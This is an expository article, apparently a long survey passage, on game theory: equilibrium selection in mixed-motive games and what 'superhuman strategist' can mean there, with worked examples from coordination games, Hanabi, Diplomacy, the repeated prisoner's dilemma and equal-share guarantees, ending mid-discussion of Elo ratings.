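# Equilibrium selection and the missing optimum in games where interests partly align

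## Mixed-motive games, equilibria and self-play

Equilibrium selection is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Many games have more than one stable way of playing, and the rules alone do not determine which one the players will adopt or which one they should. For example, driving works if everyone keeps left or if everyone keeps right, and nothing about cars or roads makes either side correct. The best side for a driver depends on which side the other drivers use.

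The problem began to matter in practice once computer programs started beating the best human players at chess, Go and poker. "Better than any human" has a fairly clear meaning in those games, but a much less clear one where players' interests partly align, as in negotiations, alliances and most teamwork, because a strategy that does very well in one group can do badly in the next. Researchers disagree on whether "superhuman strategist" still means anything in such settings.

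### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation a player can face. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy". A policy may involve chance, such as playing one move a third of the time and another the rest of the time.

A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against given policies of the others. A set of policies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by changing alone. Write π for the players' policies and u for a player's average payoff. The condition is then that, for every player i and every alternative policy π′,

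u_i(π_i, π_others) ≥ u_i(π′, π_others).

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise. Two players in an equilibrium might still both gain by changing together, and a game can have more than one equilibrium.

A player's security level, also called the maximin value, is the highest average payoff the player can guarantee whatever the others do. Each policy has a worst case, which is the lowest average payoff the other players could force on a player using it. The security level is the highest of these worst-case payoffs.

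### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to the same total, so with two players, one's gain is the other's loss. The smallest interesting case is matching pennies. Both players secretly pick heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
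| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Garrido-Merchán (2026) finds in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that in each of the four cells of the payoff matrix, one player would gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time and average 0 each. The security level is also 0, since a player who tosses a fair coin averages 0 against any opponent.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other player can hold them. Game theorists call this number the value of the game.

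All equilibria of such a game have that same value. Suppose (a, b) and (c, d) are both equilibria, where a and c are policies for the first player, b and d are policies for the second, and u is the first player's payoff, which the second player wants to minimize. Since b is a best response to a, switching to d cannot lower the payoff, so u(a, d) ≥ u(a, b). Since c is a best response to d, switching to a cannot raise the payoff, so u(a, d) ≤ u(c, d). Hence u(a, b) ≤ u(c, d). Swapping the two equilibria and repeating the steps gives u(c, d) ≤ u(a, b), so the two payoffs are equal. Since u(a, d) lies between them, it has the same value.

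In a two-player zero-sum game, players who have learned different equilibria can play each other, and neither is worse off than if both had learned the same one. An equilibrium policy also earns at least the value of the game against any opponent, because an equilibrium opponent is already the worst case.

This guarantee against losing is fairly modest. In matching pennies, a player who chooses by coin toss still averages 0 against someone who always shows heads, while a best response would win every round. Equilibria also differ in some respects. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) compared the equilibria that different algorithms pick in small zero-sum games and found that the choice had a downstream effect, though it was less than 0.02 in Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker.

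### Common-payoff and mixed-motive games

A general-sum game does not constrain the payoffs, so players can gain or lose together. Common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same score, are one extreme of this class. In Garrido-Merchán's smallest example, two players each send one of two symbols, and both score 1 if the symbols match.

| | Symbol 0 | Symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbol 0** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
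| **Symbol 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two players score 1 for sending the same bit and 0 otherwise, "both send 0" and "both send 1" are both equilibria. If each player follows a different equilibrium, they score 0, whereas mixing equilibrium strategies this way is safe in matching pennies. A player can guarantee an expected score of 0.5, the security level, by tossing a coin, but this gives up half of the available score. Following either equilibrium could earn the full score, but it guarantees nothing because the other player may be following the other one.

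The two players in this game have no reason to work against each other, and the best result for the pair is obvious. But neither player has a best policy independent of the other's. They need a convention, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate and lasts because each player expects the other to follow it.

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. In the traditional example, called "battle of the sexes", two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football.

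| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both outings are equilibria, and now the players also disagree on which is better. If each holds out for their favourite, both get nothing. In a third equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then end up in different places with probability 5/9, and each earns 2/3 on average, which is less than either would get by always going along with the other's favourite. This average is also each player's security level. Garrido-Merchán concludes that "the algorithm converged to a Nash equilibrium" is not a claim about performance, since in this game it is true of a player who earns 2 and of one who earns 2/3.

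Some mixed-motive games have only one equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is easy to find, but both players defect and earn 1 each, when they would each have earned 3 by cooperating.

### Self-play

Self-play means training a policy by having it play against or alongside copies of itself. In outline:

1. Start with a policy that acts more or less at random.
2. Let copies of it play many games.
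3. Adjust the policy so that choices which led to higher scores become more likely.
4. Put the adjusted policy in every seat and go back to step 2.

Self-play needs no human games or outside opponents, and the opposition improves at the same rate as the learner. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes it as a self-reinforcing loop, used in the hope that continually improving strategies must end up optimal.

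Policies trained by self-play need not settle at an equilibrium. In matching pennies, a learner that always picks the single best reply to the previous version of its opponent cycles through the four cells of the payoff table forever. The usual fix is to average all the policies produced during training. Under suitable learning rules, this average approaches an equilibrium even while the latest policy keeps changing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that self-play provably converges in two-player zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess and Go, but that its plain form can cycle in poker, where some information is hidden. Poker programs therefore needed more careful versions of self-play.

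Together with the minimax theorem, this helps explain the record in chess, Go and two-player poker. It does not matter which equilibrium the training run approaches, because they are all worth the same, or that the program has never met a human, because strange play by the opponent cannot push its average below the value of the game. Real programs only get near an equilibrium, so their guarantee is approximate. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) add in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. They also point out that in games that involve cooperation with people, even infinite computing power would not restore the guarantee, because there may be any number of workable conventions and people use only a few of them.

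In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) measure the loss by a policy's vulnerability, which is its payoff with its training partners minus its payoff with the worst new players it might meet. An equilibrium policy has a vulnerability of zero in a two-player zero-sum game, but 1, the whole score, in the two-symbol game.

They also point out that, outside special classes of games, the standard learning rules are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. The rules instead reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser arrangement in which the players' choices may depend on one another through their shared training history, which a newcomer lacks. Self-play can still work without a theoretical guarantee. The usual example is six-player poker, where programs based on self-play beat professionals.

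### Cross-play

Suppose two laboratories run self-play on the two-symbol game. One run settles on "always send 0" and the other on "always send 1". Each finds an optimal joint policy and reports a score of 1, but when a player from the first run is paired with a player from the second, they score 0. The average of the two reported scores is still 1, so it doesn't show that the policies are incompatible.

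Cross-play tests how well agents from separate training runs coordinate by pairing them and recording their joint score, which is also called cross-play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends it as a first test that is easy to run, on the reasoning that agents that fail with partners trained by the same method are unlikely to succeed with other agents, let alone with people. Zero-shot coordination is the task of designing a training method whose separately trained agents coordinate the first time they meet. To test coordination with people, researchers often use a human proxy, a model trained to imitate human play, because testing with human volunteers is slow and expensive.

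In cross-play, mismatched conventions can be worse than no convention. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or B and sends one of two symbols, and the receiver must name the state. A receiver who ignores the symbol and guesses is right half the time, but a receiver paired with a sender from a different run that settled on the opposite code is wrong every time.

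### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who share one score, and *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed it as a test for AI research. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. The team tries to build one pile per colour in ascending order and scores one point per card in the piles, up to 25.

Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. The team has eight tokens and recovers one with each discard. Three misplayed cards end the game with a score of 0.

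The players may not exchange any other information, so a good team reads more into a hint than its literal content. "This card is red" can mean "play it now" in one group and "do not throw it away" in another. Either convention works if everyone in the group shares it. Hanabi thus repeats the coordination problem of the two-symbol game many times.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each in charge of one European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, which let their owners keep units, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. The game uses no dice, and all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry another unit across water, or support another unit, including another player's.

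Support makes players depend on each other. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support, and a lone player rarely has enough units nearby to provide it. In the full game, players talk privately before each round of orders, but their promises are not binding. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), players need alliances to get ahead of evenly matched opponents, but only one player can win, so alliances usually end, often in a betrayal that the traitor has prepared with friendly messages. In "no-press" Diplomacy, players exchange no messages and can signal only through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit.

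If nobody reaches 18 centres, the remaining players can agree to a draw, which researchers mostly score by sum of squares. A player with C centres receives C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. For example, final holdings of 16, 10 and 8 centres give scores of 61%, 24% and 15%. An outright winner takes 100%. The scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 1/7, or about 14.3%, the baseline for any agent's result in the seven-player game.

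Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) call Diplomacy zero-sum in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, which is true by definition because the total is fixed. Yet it is also a mixed-motive game, because with more than two players a fixed total no longer sets every pair of players against each other. Suppose six players hold 5 centres each and the seventh holds 4. Each player with 5 centres scores 15.1%. If two of them join forces and each take 2 centres from a third, both rise to 25.8% and the third drops to 0.5%. Any two players can gain together at a third's expense in this way, so each must choose whom to trust. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) treats this as the defining feature of zero-sum games with more than two players.

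The minimax guarantee also fails with more than two players, even when payoffs sum to zero. In a three-player game from MacQueen and Wright, A and B can attack each other or attack C, while C can relax or defend. When A and B attack each other and C relaxes, all three earn 0 and no one gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if A and B both attack C, each gains 1 and C loses 2, although C has kept to its equilibrium policy. The popular France against Austria variant of Diplomacy has only two powers, so no players can combine against a third. It is a two-player zero-sum game, and the guarantee holds again.

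### Four views

Researchers disagree about what this means for the idea of a superhuman strategist. Some hold that no strategist is best against everyone in mixed-motive games, so none can be called superhuman. Others reply that once the other players are fixed, the best strategy is well defined as the best response to them. Some game theorists, using ideas such as focal points and risk dominance, argue that reasoning alone can pick the equilibrium, so good enough reasoners would arrive at the same one. Still others think the skill lies in adapting quickly to whoever is playing.

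The papers disagree about whether separate self-play runs produce compatible strategies and whether agents trained apart can arrive at the same convention. They also disagree about whether agents trained without human data play well with people, whether a good model of people is enough to beat them, and whether greater skill brings a larger share of what the players bargain over.

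## The view that no strategist is best against everyone

For someone who acts alone, an optimal strategy is the one that earns the most, on average, in their environment. When that environment includes other people with their own aims, which strategy earns the most depends on what those people do. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) conclude in their textbook *Multiagent Systems* that the notion of an optimal strategy for a given agent "is not meaningful" in such settings. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) likewise point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that a strategy can't be assessed on its own, because its quality depends on the other players' strategies.

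These papers are about how to define and compute solutions to games, not whether a machine could be a superhuman negotiator. The argument against the superhuman strategist is a reconstruction that combines their points.

Calling a strategist the best without qualification requires a ranking of policies that stays the same whoever else is playing. In two-player zero-sum games, ranking policies by their worst-case payoff works. The top policy earns at least the value of the game, and a competent opponent would not let anyone earn more. In other games, policies can still be ranked this way, but the top one may earn less than two ordinary players do when they happen to agree with each other. Any ranking that rewards agreement depends on whom the player has to agree with. On this view, "the best strategist" is an incomplete description until the other players are specified.

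### Rock-paper-scissors has no universal best reply either

No policy is a best response to every opponent, but this is as true of zero-sum games as it is of games where interests partly align, so it doesn't distinguish the two. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best reply to someone who always throws rock, and scissors is the best reply to someone who always throws paper. The equilibrium policy throws each a third of the time and, like the coin toss in matching pennies, averages 0 against every opponent.

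Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate this with a rock-paper-scissors championship held in Toronto in 2005 with 495 entrants. The winner, a local lawyer, said that he read his competitors' minds. They write that an equilibrium player would not have won. They admit to some humour in the example, and the claim is slightly too strong. An equilibrium player wins half of all matches against any opponent, weak or strong. Winning a plain knockout of that size takes about nine wins in a row, so an equilibrium player's chance of the title is about 1 in 500, the same as the average entrant's.

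In rock-paper-scissors, the guaranteed payoff is 0, which is also the most a player can expect against good opponents, so the guarantee is worth having. In general-sum games, the guaranteed payoff can be lower than what a player could expect against good opponents. In an earlier survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) contrast maximin policies with Nash equilibrium policies. A maximin policy tells a player what to do without assuming anything about the other players. A Nash equilibrium policy, they argue, has "no prescriptive force", and when there are several equilibria, the players would need an oracle to tell them all which one to use.

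Outside two-player zero-sum games, there is no guarantee that maximin policies form equilibria or that all equilibria give the same payoffs. Garrido-Merchán goes further and writes that nothing of this rule survives in other games. That is an overstatement, since in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is both the maximin policy and the only equilibrium policy.

### The opera and football game in numbers

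In the evening-out game from the previous section, no strategy is best against every opponent. The row and column players get 2 and 1 respectively if both go to the opera, 1 and 2 if both go to the football match, and nothing if they choose different events.

Two players who have each learned the equilibrium that favours themselves both earn 0. The zero-sum proof ruled this out because, when one player's loss is the other's gain, a player who leaves an equilibrium cannot hurt the other. In this game, if both players are at the opera and the column player switches to the football, the column player loses 1 and the row player loses 2.

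Now let the row player ignore equilibria and play as safely as possible. Say they go to the opera with probability p.

- If the column player goes to the opera, the row player averages 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p.
- If the column player goes to the football, the row player averages 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p.

The row player's guarantee is the smaller of these two numbers. (A column player who randomises only produces an average of the two, so cannot push the row player any lower.) Raising p raises the one and lowers the other, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal:

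2p = 1 − p, so p = 1/3, and the guarantee is 2/3.

That is less than the 1 that the row player earns in the worse of the two pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises.

The third equilibrium, in which both players randomise, also pays each player 2/3, the amount each can guarantee, but the row player's equilibrium strategy differs from the security strategy. It chooses the opera with probability 2/3 rather than 1/3, and it earns only 1/3 against a partner who always chooses football.

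| Row player's policy | Partner at the opera | Partner at the football | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opera | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always football | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opera with probability 2/3 (equilibrium) | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Opera with probability 1/3 (safest) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If both players play safe, each goes to the other's favourite two thirds of the time, so they miss each other on five evenings out of nine and average 2/3 each. This is not an equilibrium, because a row player who knew that the partner was playing safe would always go to the opera and earn 4/3 on average.

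Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe minimax regret as an alternative to maximin for a player who knows nothing about the others. A player's regret is the difference between their payoff and what the best reply to the others' actual choices would have given them. Under minimax regret, the player chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example, the row player's payoff is 100 or just under 1 in the top row, and 2 or 1 in the bottom row, depending on the column. A player using maximin chooses the bottom row because its worst payoff is slightly higher. Under minimax regret, the same player chooses the top row, because choosing the bottom one could mean missing out on 98.

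Minimax regret makes matters worse in the evening-out game. A row player who chooses the opera risks a regret of 1, and one who chooses the football risks a regret of 2, so a row player following the rule chooses the opera. By the same reasoning the column player chooses the football, and the two always miss each other. If they may randomise, the rule leads them to the third equilibrium, where each has an expected payoff of 2/3.

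One might instead judge each outcome by how good it is for the pair. Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain that adding up the payoffs doesn't work in general, because the units of one person's payoffs are arbitrary. Multiplying all of that person's payoffs by 1,000 may change which outcome has the largest total. The standard alternative is to look for Pareto optimal outcomes, where no other outcome makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. This rules out every mismatch but leaves both shared evenings, with no way to choose between them.

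For a learning program, the problem in practice is overfitting. Some training methods repeatedly compute an equilibrium among the policies found so far and then train a best response to it. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in general-sum games, and in games with more than two players, these responses overfit to one equilibrium. How often trained programs end up incompatible is an empirical question, but a Diplomacy agent trained from scratch did settle on play that clashed with the play of agents built from human games.

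### Repetition and the folk theorem

Repeating a game lets players cooperate, since people who meet again can punish and reward each other, but it also multiplies the equilibria. The effect is clear in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium when played once.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players repeat this game indefinitely and each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ lies between 0 and 1. γ can represent the players' patience or the probability of another round. A player using the grim trigger policy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Against this player, cooperating in every round is worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. Defecting in every round earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is worth at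 least as much when γ ≥ 1/2, so if both players are patient enough, it is an equilibrium for both to use grim trigger, and each earns 3 per round.

Two policies that always defect form an equilibrium too, and there are a great many more. The folk theorem describes how many. Game theorists knew versions of it long before anyone published a proof, hence the name. Garrido-Merchán gives the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. It uses the minmax value, the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible. With two players this equals the security level. The conditions are these:

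- The underlying game is finite, and the players repeat it for ever.
- After each round, everyone sees what everyone did.
- The players can all watch some public random event, such as a coin toss.
- Take all the combinations of average payoffs that the game can produce and that give every player strictly more than their minmax value. This set must have as many dimensions as there are players, so for two players it must be an area, not a line.

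Then for every combination in the set, some equilibrium produces it if γ is close enough to 1. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, so players would want to carry out its threats if the time came. Without the public coin toss, players can still get as close to the combination as they like.

In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax value is 1 for each player. The possible average payoffs fill a four-sided area with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). The theorem covers the part where both players earn more than 1, which is two thirds of the area. This part has corners at (1, 1), (4.33, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4.33), of which only (3, 3) is included.

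The lopsided payoffs are the surprising ones, so it helps to build one. Before each round the players toss a public coin. On heads both cooperate. On tails the row player defects and the column player cooperates anyway. If anyone departs from this plan, both defect for ever. The row player averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 per round and the column player (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. The column player has the most to gain from defecting on heads, which brings 5 now and 1 per round afterwards, compared with 3 now and an average of 1.5 afterwards. Staying with the plan is at least as good when

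3(1 − γ) + 1.5γ ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which gives γ ≥ 0.8.

If the players are more patient than that, neither gains by unilaterally abandoning the plan, even though one earns far less than half of their combined payoff.

The mirror image, in which the column player does the exploiting, is also an equilibrium. If two strategists meet and each has learned the version that favours themselves, both defect at the first tails. Each sees the other break the plan, and from then on they earn 1 per round. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium when played once, but repetition adds others, and the players disagree about which is best, as they do in the battle of the sexes.

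In matching pennies, by contrast, each player's minmax value is 0 and the payoffs add up to 0, so no combination gives both players more than 0, and the set in the theorem is empty. Even if the players repeat the game forever, they each average 0 in every equilibrium.

If the players know which round is the last, they will defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But this argument requires them to keep track of the whole game. Shoham and Leyton-Brown report that when the players are simple machines with a limited number of internal states, equilibria with some cooperation exist again if even one machine has fewer states than a number that grows exponentially with the length of the game.

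Garrido-Merchán's objection to treating equilibrium as a measure of performance applies more strongly here. An experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may only have rediscovered the threshold of 1/2. But the theorem supports the sceptical view less than it seems to, because it proves that all these equilibria exist, not that real players reach many different ones. If everyone reliably settled on (3, 3), the other equilibria would matter little in practice.

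### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, paired every program with every other, and added up the points. The winner was tit-for-tat, entered by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat won again in a second, larger tournament, whose entrants knew the results of the first. Garrido-Merchán concludes that simple reciprocating strategies did better against a varied population than either unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection.

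Axelrod concluded that no rule, including tit-for-tat, is best independently of the other entries. The best reply to a program that always defects is to defect from the first round, but the best reply to grim trigger, when γ is above 1/2, is to cooperate from the first round. A program must choose its first move before it has seen its opponent play, so it can't be a best reply to both.

Changing one entrant can change the winner of a tournament. In a hypothetical example, five programs each play ten rounds against each of the others. Three play tit-for-tat, one always cooperates and one always defects. Tit-for-tat scores 30 against any cooperative program and 9 against the defector, which scores 14 against tit-for-tat and 50 against the unconditional cooperator. Each copy of tit-for-tat therefore totals 99, ahead of the defector's 92. If a second unconditional cooperator replaces one copy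 of tit-for-tat, the defector wins with 128, while each remaining copy of tit-for-tat still totals 99.

| Program | Total with three tit-for-tats and one cooperator | Total with two of each |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (each copy) | 99 | 99 |
| Always cooperate (each copy) | 90 | 90 |
| Always defect | 92 | 128 |

Tit-for-tat plays exactly as well as before and drops from first place to second, because somebody else's entry has fed the defector.

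Tit-for-tat is not always the best reply even to itself. Garrido-Merchán calculates that at γ = 0.6, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 7.5 in total by always cooperating, but 7.81 by alternating between defection and cooperation. Tit-for-tat punishes for only one round, so an impatient player gains more from defecting than it loses from the punishment. Above γ = 2/3, cooperation is the best reply.

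Tit-for-tat also never outscores its opponent in a match. It defects only after the other player has, so the best it can do is tie. Its tournament victories came entirely from how much it and its partners earned together. A chess program that never beat an opponent would rarely win a tournament, because in chess one player's gain is the other's loss.

Axelrod's conclusion that no strategy is best against every opponent also holds for rock-paper-scissors, but the two games differ in what a player gives up for a guaranteed payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who plays safe gives up nothing against an opponent who also plays well. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee at least 1 per round by always defecting, but this gives up two thirds of the 3 per round that two reciprocators each earn.

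### How far incompetence stays well defined

Even if no policy is best, some policies may be plainly bad. One policy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the other players do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection strictly dominates cooperation, since it earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. A selfish player who cooperates in that game is therefore making a mistake, whoever the opponent is. If a machine avoided all such mistakes and people did not, it would be better than people in a sense that doesn't depend on which opponents they face.

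This reply is correct, but it rules out very little in the games at issue. For any two different policies in the evening out, the one that goes to the opera more often earns more with a partner at the opera and less with a partner at the football, so neither dominates the other. All the policies in the earlier table are therefore undominated, including the ones that can end with nothing.

Players can get more out of dominance by applying it in stages. Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrate this with the following game.

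| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player should never choose Right, which gives a payoff of 0 where Left gives 1. Once Right is eliminated, a row player who tosses a coin between Up and Down averages 1.5 against Left and 2 against Centre, while Middle gives only 1 against either, so Middle can be eliminated too. But Middle is the best reply to Right, so choosing it is a mistake only if the row player trusts the column player not to choose Right. The argument therefore depends on the opponent again.

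Repetition weakens the reply further. Shoham and colleagues give this example in their 2006 paper:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down strictly dominates Up, but the row player can earn more by repeatedly choosing Up. If the row player keeps choosing Down, an attentive column player will settle on Left, and the row player will earn 2 per round. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player will learn to choose Right, which earns the row player 3 per round and also leaves the column player better off.

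A stubborn strategy can also do well against an opponent that adapts. In the game of chicken, two players each yield or dare. Each gets 2 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. Shoham and colleagues observe in their 2003 survey that the best policy against an opponent who learns and then plays a best reply is to dare every time, since the opponent will learn to yield. The stubborn program then gets 3 per round, while the more sophisticated learner gets 1. But two programs that always dare would each get 0 every round, so this strategy isn't best against everyone either.

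A defender can answer that the proper test compares whole policies for the repeated game, not single moves. That test rightly doesn't count "always choose Up" as a mistake, but it counts hardly anything else as a mistake either. For example, a player of the repeated prisoner's dilemma might defect in every seventh round for no reason. A partner could cooperate for as long as the player keeps to that exact pattern, and defect forever once the player breaks it. If the player is patient enough, the pattern is a best response to that partner. A similar partner can be invented for almost any habit.

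Everyday judgements of incompetence are still sound because nobody expects to meet such a partner. A Diplomacy player who writes orders at random will do worse than a careful one in practically any group of people who would sit down to play. But that judgement relies on a rough idea of who those people are rather than on dominance, so anyone who accepts it is already ranking strategists against a particular set of opponents.

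## The view that the best strategy is defined once the other players are fixed

One can accept that no strategy is best against everyone and still deny that this matters. On this view, "superhuman" always meant "better than people against a stated set of other players". Chess programs were shown to be better than people by beating strong humans more often than other humans did, not by playing every possible opponent. The opponents could go unstated in chess because a nearly unbeatable policy rarely loses, whoever it plays. In a mixed-motive game the other players must be stated, but whether a program then earns more than people would in the same positions is a factual question.

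### The definition, and a ranking that reverses

Let D be a description of the other players, which gives the probability p of meeting each combination of policies in the other seats. Write u for the payoff. The expected payoff of a policy π is then

V(π, D) = Σ p(others) × u(π, others),

where the sum runs over all the combinations. The best strategy relative to D is the policy with the highest V, in other words the best response to that mixture of opponents. A finite game always has at least one. It never needs to involve chance, because a randomised policy only earns an average of what its ingredients earn.

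A machine is superhuman relative to D if its V is higher than that of the best people. The opponents can also be people, and they may be a different group from the people the machine is compared with. For example, a tester could check whether a program wins more from amateurs than professionals win from the same amateurs. The tester doesn't need to solve the game to do this, only to seat the program and the professionals in many games with opponents from the pool and compare their average winnings.

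The ranking of policies can depend on D, the distribution of partners. Suppose two players divide 10 coins by each secretly writing down a demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. A firm policy demands 6 and a fair policy demands 5. Everyone in the pool of partners is either modest and demands 4, or demands 5. The firm policy earns 6 from a modest partner and nothing from anyone else, while the fair policy earns 5 from everybody. If m is the share of modest partners, the firm policy averages 6m, so it does better than the fair policy when m is above 5/6.

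| Share of modest people | Firm policy (demands 6) | Fair policy (demands 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4 | 5 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |

If one person in ten raises a demand from 4 to 5, the ranking reverses, although neither policy has changed. On the population-relative view, each ranking is correct for its own pool, whereas a sceptic would conclude that neither negotiator is really better. Anyone who knows m can tell which ranking applies. The population-relative definition is only useful to someone who knows the pool well enough, and here an error of a few percentage points in m could be enough to pick the wrong winner.

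### Equal share

Comparing a program with people takes a lot of human play. In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a lower standard that needs none. In a game with n players (n > 2) where all seats are alike (or the organiser shuffles them) and the payoffs add up to a fixed total C, an agent should average at least C/n. This means 1/7 of the score in Diplomacy and breaking even in poker without a house fee.

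In a two-player zero-sum game with identical seats, any equilibrium policy meets this standard, but with three players it may not. In Ge and colleagues' example, each of three players picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two players in the majority get 1/2 each and the third gets −1. "Everyone picks 0" and "everyone picks 1" are both equilibria. A player who has learned to pick 0 and plays with two people who always pick 1 loses 1 every time, even though all three are following equilibrium policies. Tossing a coin only reduces the average loss to 1/2. The security level is therefore −1/2, and no fixed policy can guarantee breaking even on average.

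Ge and colleagues prove that an agent cannot be sure of an equal share in every such game unless its opponents all use the same strategy and do not change it quickly in response to the agent. The agent also has to learn about the opponents.

- Suppose the opponents differ. Reverse the payoffs of the majority game, so that the odd one out gets 1 and the other two lose 1/2 each. If one opponent always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, the third player lands in the majority whatever they do and loses 1/2 every time. The opponents need no secret agreement for this.
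- Suppose the opponents match each other but can adapt at will. In the original majority game, they find out which number the agent picks more often and both pick the other one. The agent then loses at least 1/2 on average.

When both conditions hold, the agent could copy the opponents. All n players would then use the same strategy in identical seats, so each would average C/n. The best response earns at least that much, and usually more.

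The first condition requires all opponents to play alike. Real opponents don't, but Ge and colleagues argue that drawing them at random from a large pool comes close to meeting it. Suppose the n − 1 opponents at each table are drawn at random from a pool of N players, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The agent's expected payoff then differs by at most 2(n − 2)²/N from what it would earn if every opponent played the pool's average strategy. For a six-player table and a pool of 10,000, the difference is at most 0.0032. For a seven-player table and a pool of 20 experts, the formula gives 2.5, which is more than the whole range of payoffs, so it guarantees nothing. The formula also doesn't cover players who choose their tables or arrive with friends.

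Against a fixed pool, an agent can secure its share with Hedge, a standard learning rule that gives each action a weight and raises the weights of actions that would have earned more in past games. After T games, its average payoff is very likely to fall short of the best single action's by no more than a constant times √(1/T), so playing four times as many games halves this bound. If the pool changes slowly, a more elaborate rule can keep the average shortfall to the order of (W/T)^(1/3), measured against the best action in each game. Here W is the sum of the largest changes in any action's expected payoff from each game to the next.

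Copying what one opponent did in the previous game does surprisingly well. Its expected average is at most (W + 1)/T below an equal share. With 10,000 games and W = 100, that is about 0.01, while the learner's (W/T)^(1/3) is about 0.22 before any constants. The learner, though, is designed to exploit the pool, not just match it. If the pool has few weaknesses and drifts at a moderate speed, copying can do better than the learner. The paper also proves that no method can improve much on either bound in the worst case.

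To test whether self-play could secure an equal share, Ge and colleagues ran the majority game against opponents who picked 0 with probability 49% and 1 with probability 51%. Hedge, which used these probabilities, settled on 1 in all 100 runs and gained about 0.01 per game. Self-play settled on 0 in 42% to 52% of the runs, depending on the variant, and lost about 0.01 per game in those runs. Even variants that started from a copy of the opponents' strategy sometimes settled on 0. The opponents' mix was almost exactly at the point where the better choice changes, so the result shows that self-play can fail but doesn't show that it often does. Programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at six-player poker.

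An equal share falls some way short of superhuman play. A copy of the average player gets it, and a good human gets much more against a weak pool. An equal share is also undefined in games where the total varies. In the coin-splitting game, for example, two fair players share 10 coins, a fair and a modest player share 9, and a firm and a fair player get none.

### What Elo ratings assume

Most leaderboards report a rating instead of a payoff. Arpad Elo's system, which chess federations use, gives each player a number r and estimates the probability that A beats B as

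1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)).

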